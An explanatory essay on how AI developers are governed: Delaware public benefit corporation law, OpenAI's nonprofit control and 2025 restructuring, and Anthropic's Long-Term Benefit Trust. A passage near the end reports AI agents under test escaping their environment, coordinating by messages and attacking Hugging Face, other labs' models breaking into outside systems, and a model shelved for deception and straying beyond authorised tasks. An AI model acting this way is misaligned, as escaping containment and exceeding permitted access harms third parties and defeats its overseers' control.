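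Someone would have to record the relevant facts in advance, such as how long each developer tests a model before release and what share of its compute goes to safety research. Comparing companies with nonprofits is harder. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its models together with their training data, which the leading companies don't do. But it has always had far less money than those companies, and its models are well behind theirs. It may have kept its principles because of its legal form, or because it never tried to build the most capable models.

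## What does becoming a public benefit corporation change?

Inflection, Anthropic and OpenAI's main business all took the form of a public benefit corporation. It is the alternative closest to an ordinary startup, because stockholders still elect the board. It differs in what directors must consider when they make a decision and in how they can defend that decision afterwards.

### What the Delaware statute requires

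*Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law, requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be any good effect, or any reduction of a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders. Lantern, the X-ray company, could name "better diagnosis for patients in rural areas", or something as broad as "progress in medical technology", which would cover almost anything it might sell.

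Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit, but it sets no weights or minimum for any of them. If Lantern's board usually put profit first but gave the rural clinics some weight in each decision, it would be hard to show that the board had broken the rule.

The same section protects directors accused of getting the balance wrong. They have done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If a director without a conflict fails to balance, that failure doesn't count as bad faith under the usual charter clause that spares directors from paying damages, unless the charter says otherwise.

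At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit. The board itself sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses how well the company did. The statement includes all three, along with the relevant facts. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but its charter or bylaws can require both.

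Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Dammann (2024) points out in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* that even a city whose economy the charter promises to support can't sue. Stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

This makes a large difference for the biggest companies. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, stockholders would need about $25 billion of its unlisted shares to bring a case. At Anthropic, they have needed only $2 million of shares since the company listed in November. But even a stockholder who qualifies may have little to gain from suing, because neglecting a mission often costs stockholders no money, so there may be no damages to claim.

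### How a company adopts or drops the form

Founders can make a company a PBC when they incorporate it. An existing company converts by amending its charter, which requires board approval and a stockholder vote. When Delaware's PBC law took effect in August 2013, the amendment needed the votes of 90 percent of the outstanding shares. The state lowered this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Giving up PBC status also required a two-thirds vote until 2020, when the state lowered that to a majority.

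Under the first rule, Lantern's investors could have blocked a conversion after the first funding round with their 20 percent. Under the current rule, the founders could win the vote with their 64 percent, unless the investors had negotiated a veto over charter changes, as the first venture investor at Trados did. After the third round, the investors hold 49 percent and need only a few of the staff's votes to end PBC status. The board would still have to approve the change, but stockholders who can win that vote can usually elect a different board.

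A company can make its PBC status harder to end by writing a requirement for more than a simple majority vote into its charter. Dammann examined all 19 PBCs that had been listed on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to buy another business. Only four had this requirement. Thirteen of the other 15 required more than a simple majority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a clause. Nine of the 19 had shares with different voting rights, which protect a mission only while the founders support it.

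Dammann reads this charitably, noting that most of the law firms that took these companies public had done so only once, and that those with more experience tended to write stronger protections. Future charters may therefore improve. But some of these companies may have wanted to keep an easy way out.

### The craigslist case

Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend generosity, such as Lantern's discount for rural clinics, as good for stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark*, two directors refused to make that argument.

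The classified advertising site craigslist charged nothing for most of its listings. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together owned more than 70 percent of it, and eBay owned 28.4 percent. After eBay launched a rival site in the United States, the two men responded in January 2008 by changing the rules for electing the board and adopting a poison pill that made it hard for eBay to sell its stake in one piece. They also offered new shares on terms they expected eBay to refuse, which cut eBay's holding to 24.9 percent, just below the 25 percent that would have let it choose one of the three directors under the old rules.

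Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service mission after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. The judge, William Chandler, didn't believe this was their real motive. He found that they had wanted to punish eBay for competing. He also rejected the argument itself. In his 2010 Delaware opinion, he wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but that they had chosen a for-profit company and taken millions of dollars from eBay. Directors of such a company must work to promote its value for stockholders, he wrote, and "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the pill and the share issue and let the new election rules stand.

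The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. Chandler didn't order craigslist to charge for its listings, and he wrote that courts won't question a rational judgement that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular company culture will eventually benefit stockholders. He reviewed the pill more strictly because directors can use pills to entrench themselves. He noted that if the two men had owned all of the company, there would have been nobody to object. The case is mostly a warning to founders who sell a large stake to an investor and then say openly that they don't intend to maximise its value.

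### One decision under both forms

Suppose Lantern has built a version of its software that reads X-rays with no doctor checking the result. In tests, it misses one collapsed lung in fifty. The finance team expects it to earn $20 million a year, even after paying the patients it harms. The board decides not to sell it, and an investor with 5 percent of the shares sues.

If Lantern is an ordinary corporation, the directors will probably win by saying that a few missed diagnoses could ruin its reputation with hospitals. The investor's best hope is to find minutes in which the board agreed that selling the product would make stockholders richer, even after accounting for any harm to Lantern's reputation, but refused to sell it in order to protect patients. Chandler's opinion would then help the investor, though a judge might still find a rational link between the refusal and long-term value.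 A careful lawyer would tell the directors to write down the commercial reason even if it wasn't the one that persuaded them.

If Lantern is a PBC, the directors can write down the real reason for their decision. The minutes would then be evidence that they had weighed the patients' interests against the money. The investor's suit would almost certainly fail, because the investor would have to show that the directors hadn't informed themselves, had a personal stake, or had made a decision no sensible person would approve.

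Now suppose the board of the same PBC decides to sell the product, and a stockholder who cares about the patients sues. The directors answer that many rural clinics have no radiologist, that a program that catches 49 of 50 collapsed lungs is better than nothing, and that the profits will pay for more clinics. If they read the test results and had no personal stake, the same rule protects them. An injured patient could sue over a defective product, like a customer of any company, but could not enforce the charter.

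The PBC form therefore allows the directors to refuse but does not require them to. The investor who lost in court can still vote against them at the next election.

### The first ruling on directors' duties

For almost thirteen years, no court directly tested the duties of PBC directors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), the first case law on those duties came in July 2026, when Cook (2026) decided a dispute about a student lender in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

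MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students in North America. At the start of 2025 it was short of cash and about to break its promise to lenders to keep at least $17 million on hand. Two investment funds already owned a quarter of its stock, and it owed them nearly $109 million. They offered a new loan on condition that they could turn the old debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The funds would end up with about 85 percent of the company, seven seats on the board and a veto over most large decisions. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. The company never held one, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

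The stockholders who sued argued that the committee should have looked harder for a better offer. Cook, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the case. He held that directors of a PBC who sell control have no duty to get the best price, because they must balance price against other interests. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) put it more strongly, writing that directors "can and must" balance these interests. Cook left open whether courts should review such sales more strictly than everyday decisions.

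The stockholders lost mainly because their complaint was only about money. Cook reasoned that a plaintiff has to address all three interests to show that PBC directors were uninformed, and this complaint didn't allege that the committee had ignored the students. The stockholders later argued that no balancing had taken place, but they hadn't asked to see the company's records, which might have shown whether it had.

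The ruling also helps investors who pressure a PBC's board. Stockholders sometimes sue an outside party for helping directors breach their duties. Cook explained that the statute treats protected directors as having met their duties, so there is no breach that anyone else could have helped with. Some of Delaware's other protections for directors leave such claims open.

So the first directors to benefit from this protection were handing control of the company to two funds, not turning down money for the sake of a mission. That may have been the best outcome for the students, since MPower might otherwise have defaulted, but the court did not need to decide whether it was.

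### The B Corp label

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. A state grants PBC status to any company whose charter includes the required language, while the B Corp label that Etsy gave up comes from B Lab, a private organization. *A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) describes a third category, the "benefit corporation", a slightly older legal form that B Lab developed and many states adopted. It commits a company to a general public benefit, whereas Delaware law requires a specific one. Dammann counted 42 states with some version of these laws as of the end of 2023.

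B Lab charges a fee to certify companies, based on how they treat their staff, customers, suppliers and surroundings. Companies have to renew their certification periodically, so B Lab can take it away, whereas no Delaware official checks whether a PBC is doing what it promised. But Dammann observes that certification reflects past conduct and can't bind a company in the future. Of his 19 listed PBCs, 12 were certified or had a certified subsidiary. Plum Organics remained a PBC after dropping its certification, and Etsy was certified without being a PBC, so having one status isn't evidence that a company has the other.

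### What listed PBCs have done

The education company Laureate became the first listed PBC in February 2017. In 2021, Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. Its charter commits it to making the industries it serves more productive and to creating good jobs where it operates. Almost any successful software company could claim to do the same, so it is hard to imagine a decision this purpose would rule out.

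Two consumer companies have more definite purposes. Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for each pair it sells, and its charter refers to access to vision care. The insurer Lemonade commits itself to making charitable giving a central feature of its insurance, and gives part of its unclaimed premiums to charities that customers choose. In 2021 it gave a little over $2 million out of revenue of $128 million. Both companies kept these programmes after going public, but the giving also helps to attract customers, as organic milk did for Stonyfield.

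Dammann compared listed PBCs with similar ordinary corporations and found no clear sign that they behave differently. The two groups had similar scores for environmental and social conduct and similar board make-up, and their charters did as much to discourage stockholder lawsuits. With 19 companies, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

Compliance with reporting requirements has been poor where outsiders have been able to check it. Murray, in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, looked for the reports that benefit corporations in several states had to publish, and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. The laws were new then, and many of the companies were tiny. But McDonnell (2026), in *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, writes that many companies still do little or nothing to meet the requirement. Outsiders mostly can't tell how well Delaware PBCs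 comply, because the companies only have to send their statements to stockholders.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI is the best-known case of giving up the status. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to the state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own public purpose.

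xAI removed a public commitment from its charter about a year after making it, and the press noticed only in 2025. The removal is strong evidence of drift if we judge drift by a company's legal purpose. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because nobody has shown that xAI made different decisions while it was a benefit corporation, and it may never have treated the commitment as a constraint.

### Does more freedom for directors help the mission?

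*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) argues that directors who are free to serve groups other than stockholders will seldom do so, because their pay and job prospects depend mostly on how well stockholders do. It also argues that managers become harder to hold to account when they can justify a bad year by pointing to staff, customers or the environment, which may leave less money for everyone. The paper warns that promises to serve these groups could persuade the public that companies will protect them voluntarily, and so delay the labour laws, consumer rules and carbon taxes that would actually protect them.

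They make this argument about corporate promises in general. One of their main examples is a 2019 statement in which the heads of 181 large American companies promised to serve all their stakeholders. Most signed without asking their boards, which suggests that they didn't expect to change much. Becoming a PBC, by contrast, requires the board's agreement and a stockholder vote. But the point about pay applies to PBCs almost unchanged. Directors of a PBC can hold its stock and still count as disinterested, so the people balancing stockholders' interests against other interests may have a large personal interest in favoring stockholders.

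*Director Primacy Is Taken to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* applies the complaint about managers to PBCs, arguing that the form gives boards more discretion than anything in ordinary company law. The MPower ruling supports this. When an ordinary board sells control, a court can ask whether it sensibly pursued its one goal, but a PBC's board has three goals and can explain a disappointing result on one by pointing to the other two.

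Defenders reply that the profit rule affects behaviour even though courts rarely enforce it. According to *A Strong First Step* (2026), lawyers cite the rule when they advise directors, and companies often act as if it were fully enforceable. If so, the PBC form could matter a good deal even without lawsuits. A director who wants to delay a risky product at an ordinary company has to argue that the delay will be profitable, whereas a PBC director can argue that the delay is right even though it will cost money, and the company's lawyer will agree that this is allowed.

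McDonnell says another benefit of the form is protection against unwanted buyers. A PBC in craigslist's position could openly defend its mission with a poison pill, although a pill that looked like a punishment for one investor might still fail. All of this depends on directors who want to protect the mission.

McDonnell objects that the form is too weak for the founders who need it most. A sincere founder wants to tell customers, staff and investors that they can sue if the company abandons its purpose, but that assurance means little if the suit is bound to fail. Founders who care only about profit can adopt the form just as easily, and if enough do, the name will become meaningless. Michael Dorff, whose book on PBCs McDonnell is reviewing, would rather let the form spread first and tighten the rules later. Dammann also advises lawmakers to wait, because listed PBCs are still trying out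 different protections.

Dorff suggests that companies commit to something measurable in the meantime. A property developer, for example, could promise a fixed share of flats to tenants on low incomes, and Lantern could promise that at least half of the clinics it serves will be rural. This would make broken promises much easier to catch, but McDonnell warns that managers may then focus on the number and neglect everything it leaves out. Lantern could meet its target by giving rural clinics its oldest software. McDonnell thinks it more promising to give staff, customers and local communities a part in running the company.

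## How well has nonprofit control worked at OpenAI?

The stockholders of an ordinary PBC can vote out directors who put the mission ahead of profit. Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit appoints and removes the directors instead. OpenAI's business has worked this way since 2019. In that time, the nonprofit dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, had to take him back, and later nearly gave up control altogether.

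### A charity without owners

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It had no stockholders, so its directors chose their own successors and nobody could take a profit. Only state attorneys general, who supervise charities, had clear power to enforce the mission from outside. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

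OpenAI had no investors to pressure it, but it also had too little money for the computers it wanted. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million in donations.

### The 100-times cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership governed by the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and staff could earn a profit up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The attorneys general were still responsible for enforcement.

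OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would have to receive $1 billion before the cap applied. If the stake paid $4 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $3 billion. This was a generous limit. The fund that put $5 million into Lantern, the X-ray company, needed $420 million back, or 84 times its money. So even the rare success that pays for a whole venture fund would have stayed under the cap.

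OpenAI then grew enough for the cap to matter. Suppose an early investor bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, and later funding rounds halved the investor's percentage stake. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, the stake would be worth about 208 times its cost. Under the cap, just over half of that would have gone to the nonprofit.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 but was not part of the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap had come down to single digits. But The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules to raise the 100-times cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. After ten such increases, the $10 million investor could have kept $6.2 billion. The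 public had no say in any of these changes and mostly didn't know about them.

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article by Gad Weiss, argues that some investors can also get around a cap. A cap limits what an investor earns from its shares, but a cloud company earns money from selling computing to the startup as well. If Microsoft made a 10 percent profit on the $250 billion of computing that OpenAI has agreed to buy, it would earn $25 billion outside any cap on its shares. Large technology companies also invest for early access to new products and talent, which a cap doesn't limit either.

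Weiss adds that a cap can turn investors against spending money on safety. Suppose the same $10 million investor's stake is now worth $900 million, and OpenAI is considering a long delay to make its next model safer. The delay has an even chance of leaving the stake worth $500 million or $1.6 billion. Without a cap, the stake would be worth $1.05 billion on average after the delay, so the investor should support it. With the cap, the better result is worth only $1 billion to the investor, so the average falls to $750 million and the investor should oppose the delay.

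By the same arithmetic, though, an investor close to the cap gains little from rushing out a dangerous product for a small chance of an enormous profit, a kind of gamble that venture funds tend to like. The cap's designers were mostly worried about OpenAI becoming extraordinarily valuable, and in that case the cap would probably have done some good. It would have had almost no effect on investors while OpenAI was far below the cap.

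### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave almost no details. The dismissal took effect at once and Microsoft could not block it, so on paper, nonprofit control worked as its designers had intended.

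Altman returned five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter attributes this kind of leverage to superstakeholders. As part of the settlement, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint directors throughout, but its board had to use that power to replace most of its own members.

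Weiss treats this sort of outcome as a general weakness of independent controllers, since even directors who care only about the public may give in rather than watch the company fail. He also argues that they may be worse at spotting danger than the people they oversee. A director who visits a few times a year depends on managers for information and may not understand the product well, and so might miss a real risk or stop something safe. OpenAI's board had this problem with information, as Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

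The board also weakened its own position by having no permanent successor ready and doing little to persuade the staff, who might have stayed if they had understood the decision. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products. It found that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct didn't require it. The episode is good evidence that formal control isn't enough when staff and suppliers unite against the board. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a well-prepared board stopped the release of a dangerous model, since some of the staff might then support the board.

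### A plan to give up control

In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would own shares in but no longer control. Investors were pressing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, the Japanese company leading OpenAI's 2025 funding round, could cut its planned investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

OpenAI couldn't go ahead with its plan unchecked, because the nonprofit held charitable assets and the attorneys general could object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta of California. Critics urged both to step in. One petition to Bonta came from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, and in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petition of "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had dropped the most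 disputed part of its plan, announcing in early May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice gives both attorneys general some of the credit for that change.

This is probably the best evidence so far for starting as a charity. The nonprofit's own leaders had been ready to give up control, and public officials had the power to stop them, a power nobody would have had over an ordinary PBC.

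### The October 2025 agreements

Jennings and Bonta let the revised plan go ahead in return for written commitments. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owns 26 percent of the business, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent, and staff and other investors own 47 percent. They all hold the same ordinary stock, so returns are no longer capped.

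| | 2015 | 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board, through special shares |
| Who gets the profit | Nobody | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the nonprofit | All stockholders in proportion, including the Foundation |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general | Attorneys general | Attorneys general, who now also have written commitments, and large stockholders |

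The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole", so other stockholders may be able to remove them too. The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the company, or create other shares that can elect directors, with an exception for some acquisitions.

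OpenAI's safety commitments go further than Delaware's PBC law, which only requires directors to balance the mission against other interests. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

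When OpenAI's directors decide whether to raise the price of ChatGPT, they can weigh the extra revenue against the harm to users, as the directors of any PBC could. They must ignore revenue when deciding whether to release a model that might help criminals attack a power grid, and the committee can stop the release. A contract with an army is harder to classify, as is a new feature that keeps teenagers talking to ChatGPT for longer. Whoever classifies such decisions largely determines how far the stricter rule reaches, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who criticised the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has never explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue.

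The commitments also make enforcement easier. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a sale of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. This gives the state time to investigate at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but not a veto. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. It must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, which Delaware law doesn't require.

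The Foundation owns more than enough shares to sue the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission. But it is unlikely to, because its directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be suing themselves.

### One set of people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend the PBC's board meetings but can't vote. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the company did not respond when journalists asked how it would keep the Foundation independent.

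The overlap weakens the Foundation's most important power. If the PBC's board approved something reckless, most of the people deciding whether to replace its directors would be those same directors. They have duties to both organisations. The agreements require them to take yearly training on this conflict, and the PBC's chief compliance officer helps give the training.

OpenAI had a year to have one more director serve only on the Foundation's board, which would still leave six of the original eight on both boards. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI hadn't done so by early September 2026, less than two months before the deadline. In July, OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

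The advantage of sharing directors is that they see the business from the inside. OpenAI's board in 2023 was more independent but knew too little about what the company was doing. The current board should know much more, but it has less freedom to act against the company.

### Has the Foundation used its powers?

The dismissal of Altman was certainly an attempt by the nonprofit to impose its values on the business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen overlooked this when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values. Newer testimony also counts against his claim. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

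It is hard to know how much this shows, because OpenAI has not revealed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Managers may easily accept a delay of a few days, since it does little harm to the business. Still, a committee that has to approve releases can influence a company even if it rarely refuses, because staff will prepare for its questions.

Less reassuringly, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but didn't think they had to stop testing. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed testing three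 days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt a release couldn't have prevented this attack, because the models were still in testing. To prevent it, the committee would have needed to examine how OpenAI ran its tests, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. Anthropic and Meta also had models break into other organisations' systems by accident, so the cause may lie more in the technology, or in the hurry to test it, than in OpenAI's structure.

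OpenAI did respond to the incident by slowing some of its training. In late September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model had been more deceptive in tests and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

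Shelving a finished model costs money, so this is one of the better signs that OpenAI will sometimes put safety first. It isn't clear how much the Foundation influenced the decision, since Jain attributed it to the company's own standards. OpenAI was also under unusual public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and customers don't want a model that deceives them. A harder test would be a model that customers were eager to buy and managers wanted to release, but that the committee thought too dangerous.

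### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 he sued the company and Altman, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He had started xAI, a direct competitor, so he stood to gain if OpenAI lost.

The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in California in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations ran out, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding. OpenAI therefore won, but the verdict did not settle whether it had broken its founding promises.

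A deadline like this makes it much harder to stop mission drift through the courts. OpenAI changed in steps over many years, and each step had a plausible explanation. A donor who sues after the first step may have no proof of harm, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline. Attorneys general are better placed, because they can review a restructuring before it happens, as Jennings and Bonta did. The trial did at least put some facts on the record, including Kolter's account of the delays.

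### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 and said it was announcing the filing only because "we expect it to leak" (Fortune, *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

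Money may also have played a part. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), citing a Financial Times report of 1 December, puts the listing in the first half of 2027. In September, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less keen than it expected, so it lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by early November. Its third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion. A company losing that much money has to keep its investors happy, no matter who appoints its directors.

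If the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, people who buy OpenAI stock in an IPO won't be able to elect the company's board. They could still pressure the board by selling their stock and driving down the share price. The Foundation could also give up its Class N shares. The California agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company.

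### What the Foundation gained and what it gave up

The case for the restructuring is that the nonprofit kept its most important powers and became extremely rich. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which in theory made it the best-funded foundation in the United States (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) committed the Foundation to spending an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI risks.

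Supporters can also argue that the mission needed the money. A nonprofit living on donations would not have built ChatGPT, and its opinions about AI safety would carry much less weight. In 2025, Altman defended ending the caps by saying they had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI does have strong competitors, but the caps were also a promise about what would happen if it succeeded beyond anyone's expectations, and that is still possible.

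Mowshowitz made the opposite case in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argued that the nonprofit had previously been entitled to most of the profits of a company worth more than $500 billion, and compared the deal to a mugging in which the mugger settles for half your money. The terms of the old caps were mostly secret, so outsiders can't check his estimate. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose the caps let investors and staff take a total of $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything.

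| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion, and much worse above that. If the caps added up to less than $1 trillion, the old arrangement would have become better at a lower valuation. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Those shares would make up some of the difference in the last row, but OpenAI hasn't said how much.

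The nonprofit therefore traded its claim on an extreme success for a larger share of an ordinary one. This would be sensible for most charities, but OpenAI's founders were worried about the extreme case, in which AGI produces so much wealth and power that it matters a great deal who owns it.

The nonprofit lost some authority as well. Before the restructuring, its board could put the mission first in every decision, but now the PBC's directors have to do so only on safety and security. The old board alone would also have decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft would lose its rights to newer technology. Under the 2025 deal, outside experts would have to verify that OpenAI had reached it. At Musk's trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is hard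 to reconcile with agreements that give the Foundation the final say on safety.

Even as a grantmaker, the Foundation has started slowly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, or about half a percent of its stake. A private foundation would have to spend $10 billion, because the law requires it to pay out about 5 percent a year. The Foundation has a fair reason for spending less, since most of its wealth is in unlisted shares that are hard to sell. An IPO would solve that problem, but it would also give the Foundation a reason to want a high share price. If a safety decision lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation's stake would lose $20 billion in value.

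The nonprofit's remaining control is useful. The Foundation can still replace the whole board of the PBC and stop a release, and the attorneys general have more ways to hold it to its purpose than they had before 2025. But since Altman's return, nobody has publicly tested whether the Foundation could win a serious conflict with OpenAI's staff and investors.

OpenAI's charter, which the PBC must publish under the California agreement, includes an unusual promise that could cause such a conflict. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping that promise would probably wipe out much of the Foundation's $200 billion.

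## Can an independent trust keep Anthropic to its mission?

OpenAI's foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of the foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation owns a large stake in the company. Anthropic tried to avoid both problems by giving the power to elect most of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is run by outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust has shared power with the seven co-founders and, on one question, with the staff.

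### The trust as Anthropic designed it

In 2023 Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) wasn't enough. Unlike customers and suppliers, the public can't bargain with a company whose AI model endangers national security. PBC status lets directors consider the public's interests, but they still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust to act as a stockholder on the public's behalf.

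The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research centre, and the heads of two global health charities and of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

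The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the plan as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low.

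Most private trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as a family's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has no such beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must see that the company combines profit with its public mission and the interests of those it affects. They therefore have to balance these aims, much as a PBC's directors do, and have no duty to put safety first. The trust agreement instead lets the trust be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general can enforce the mission, but Morley and colleagues mention no public official with that role at Anthropic.

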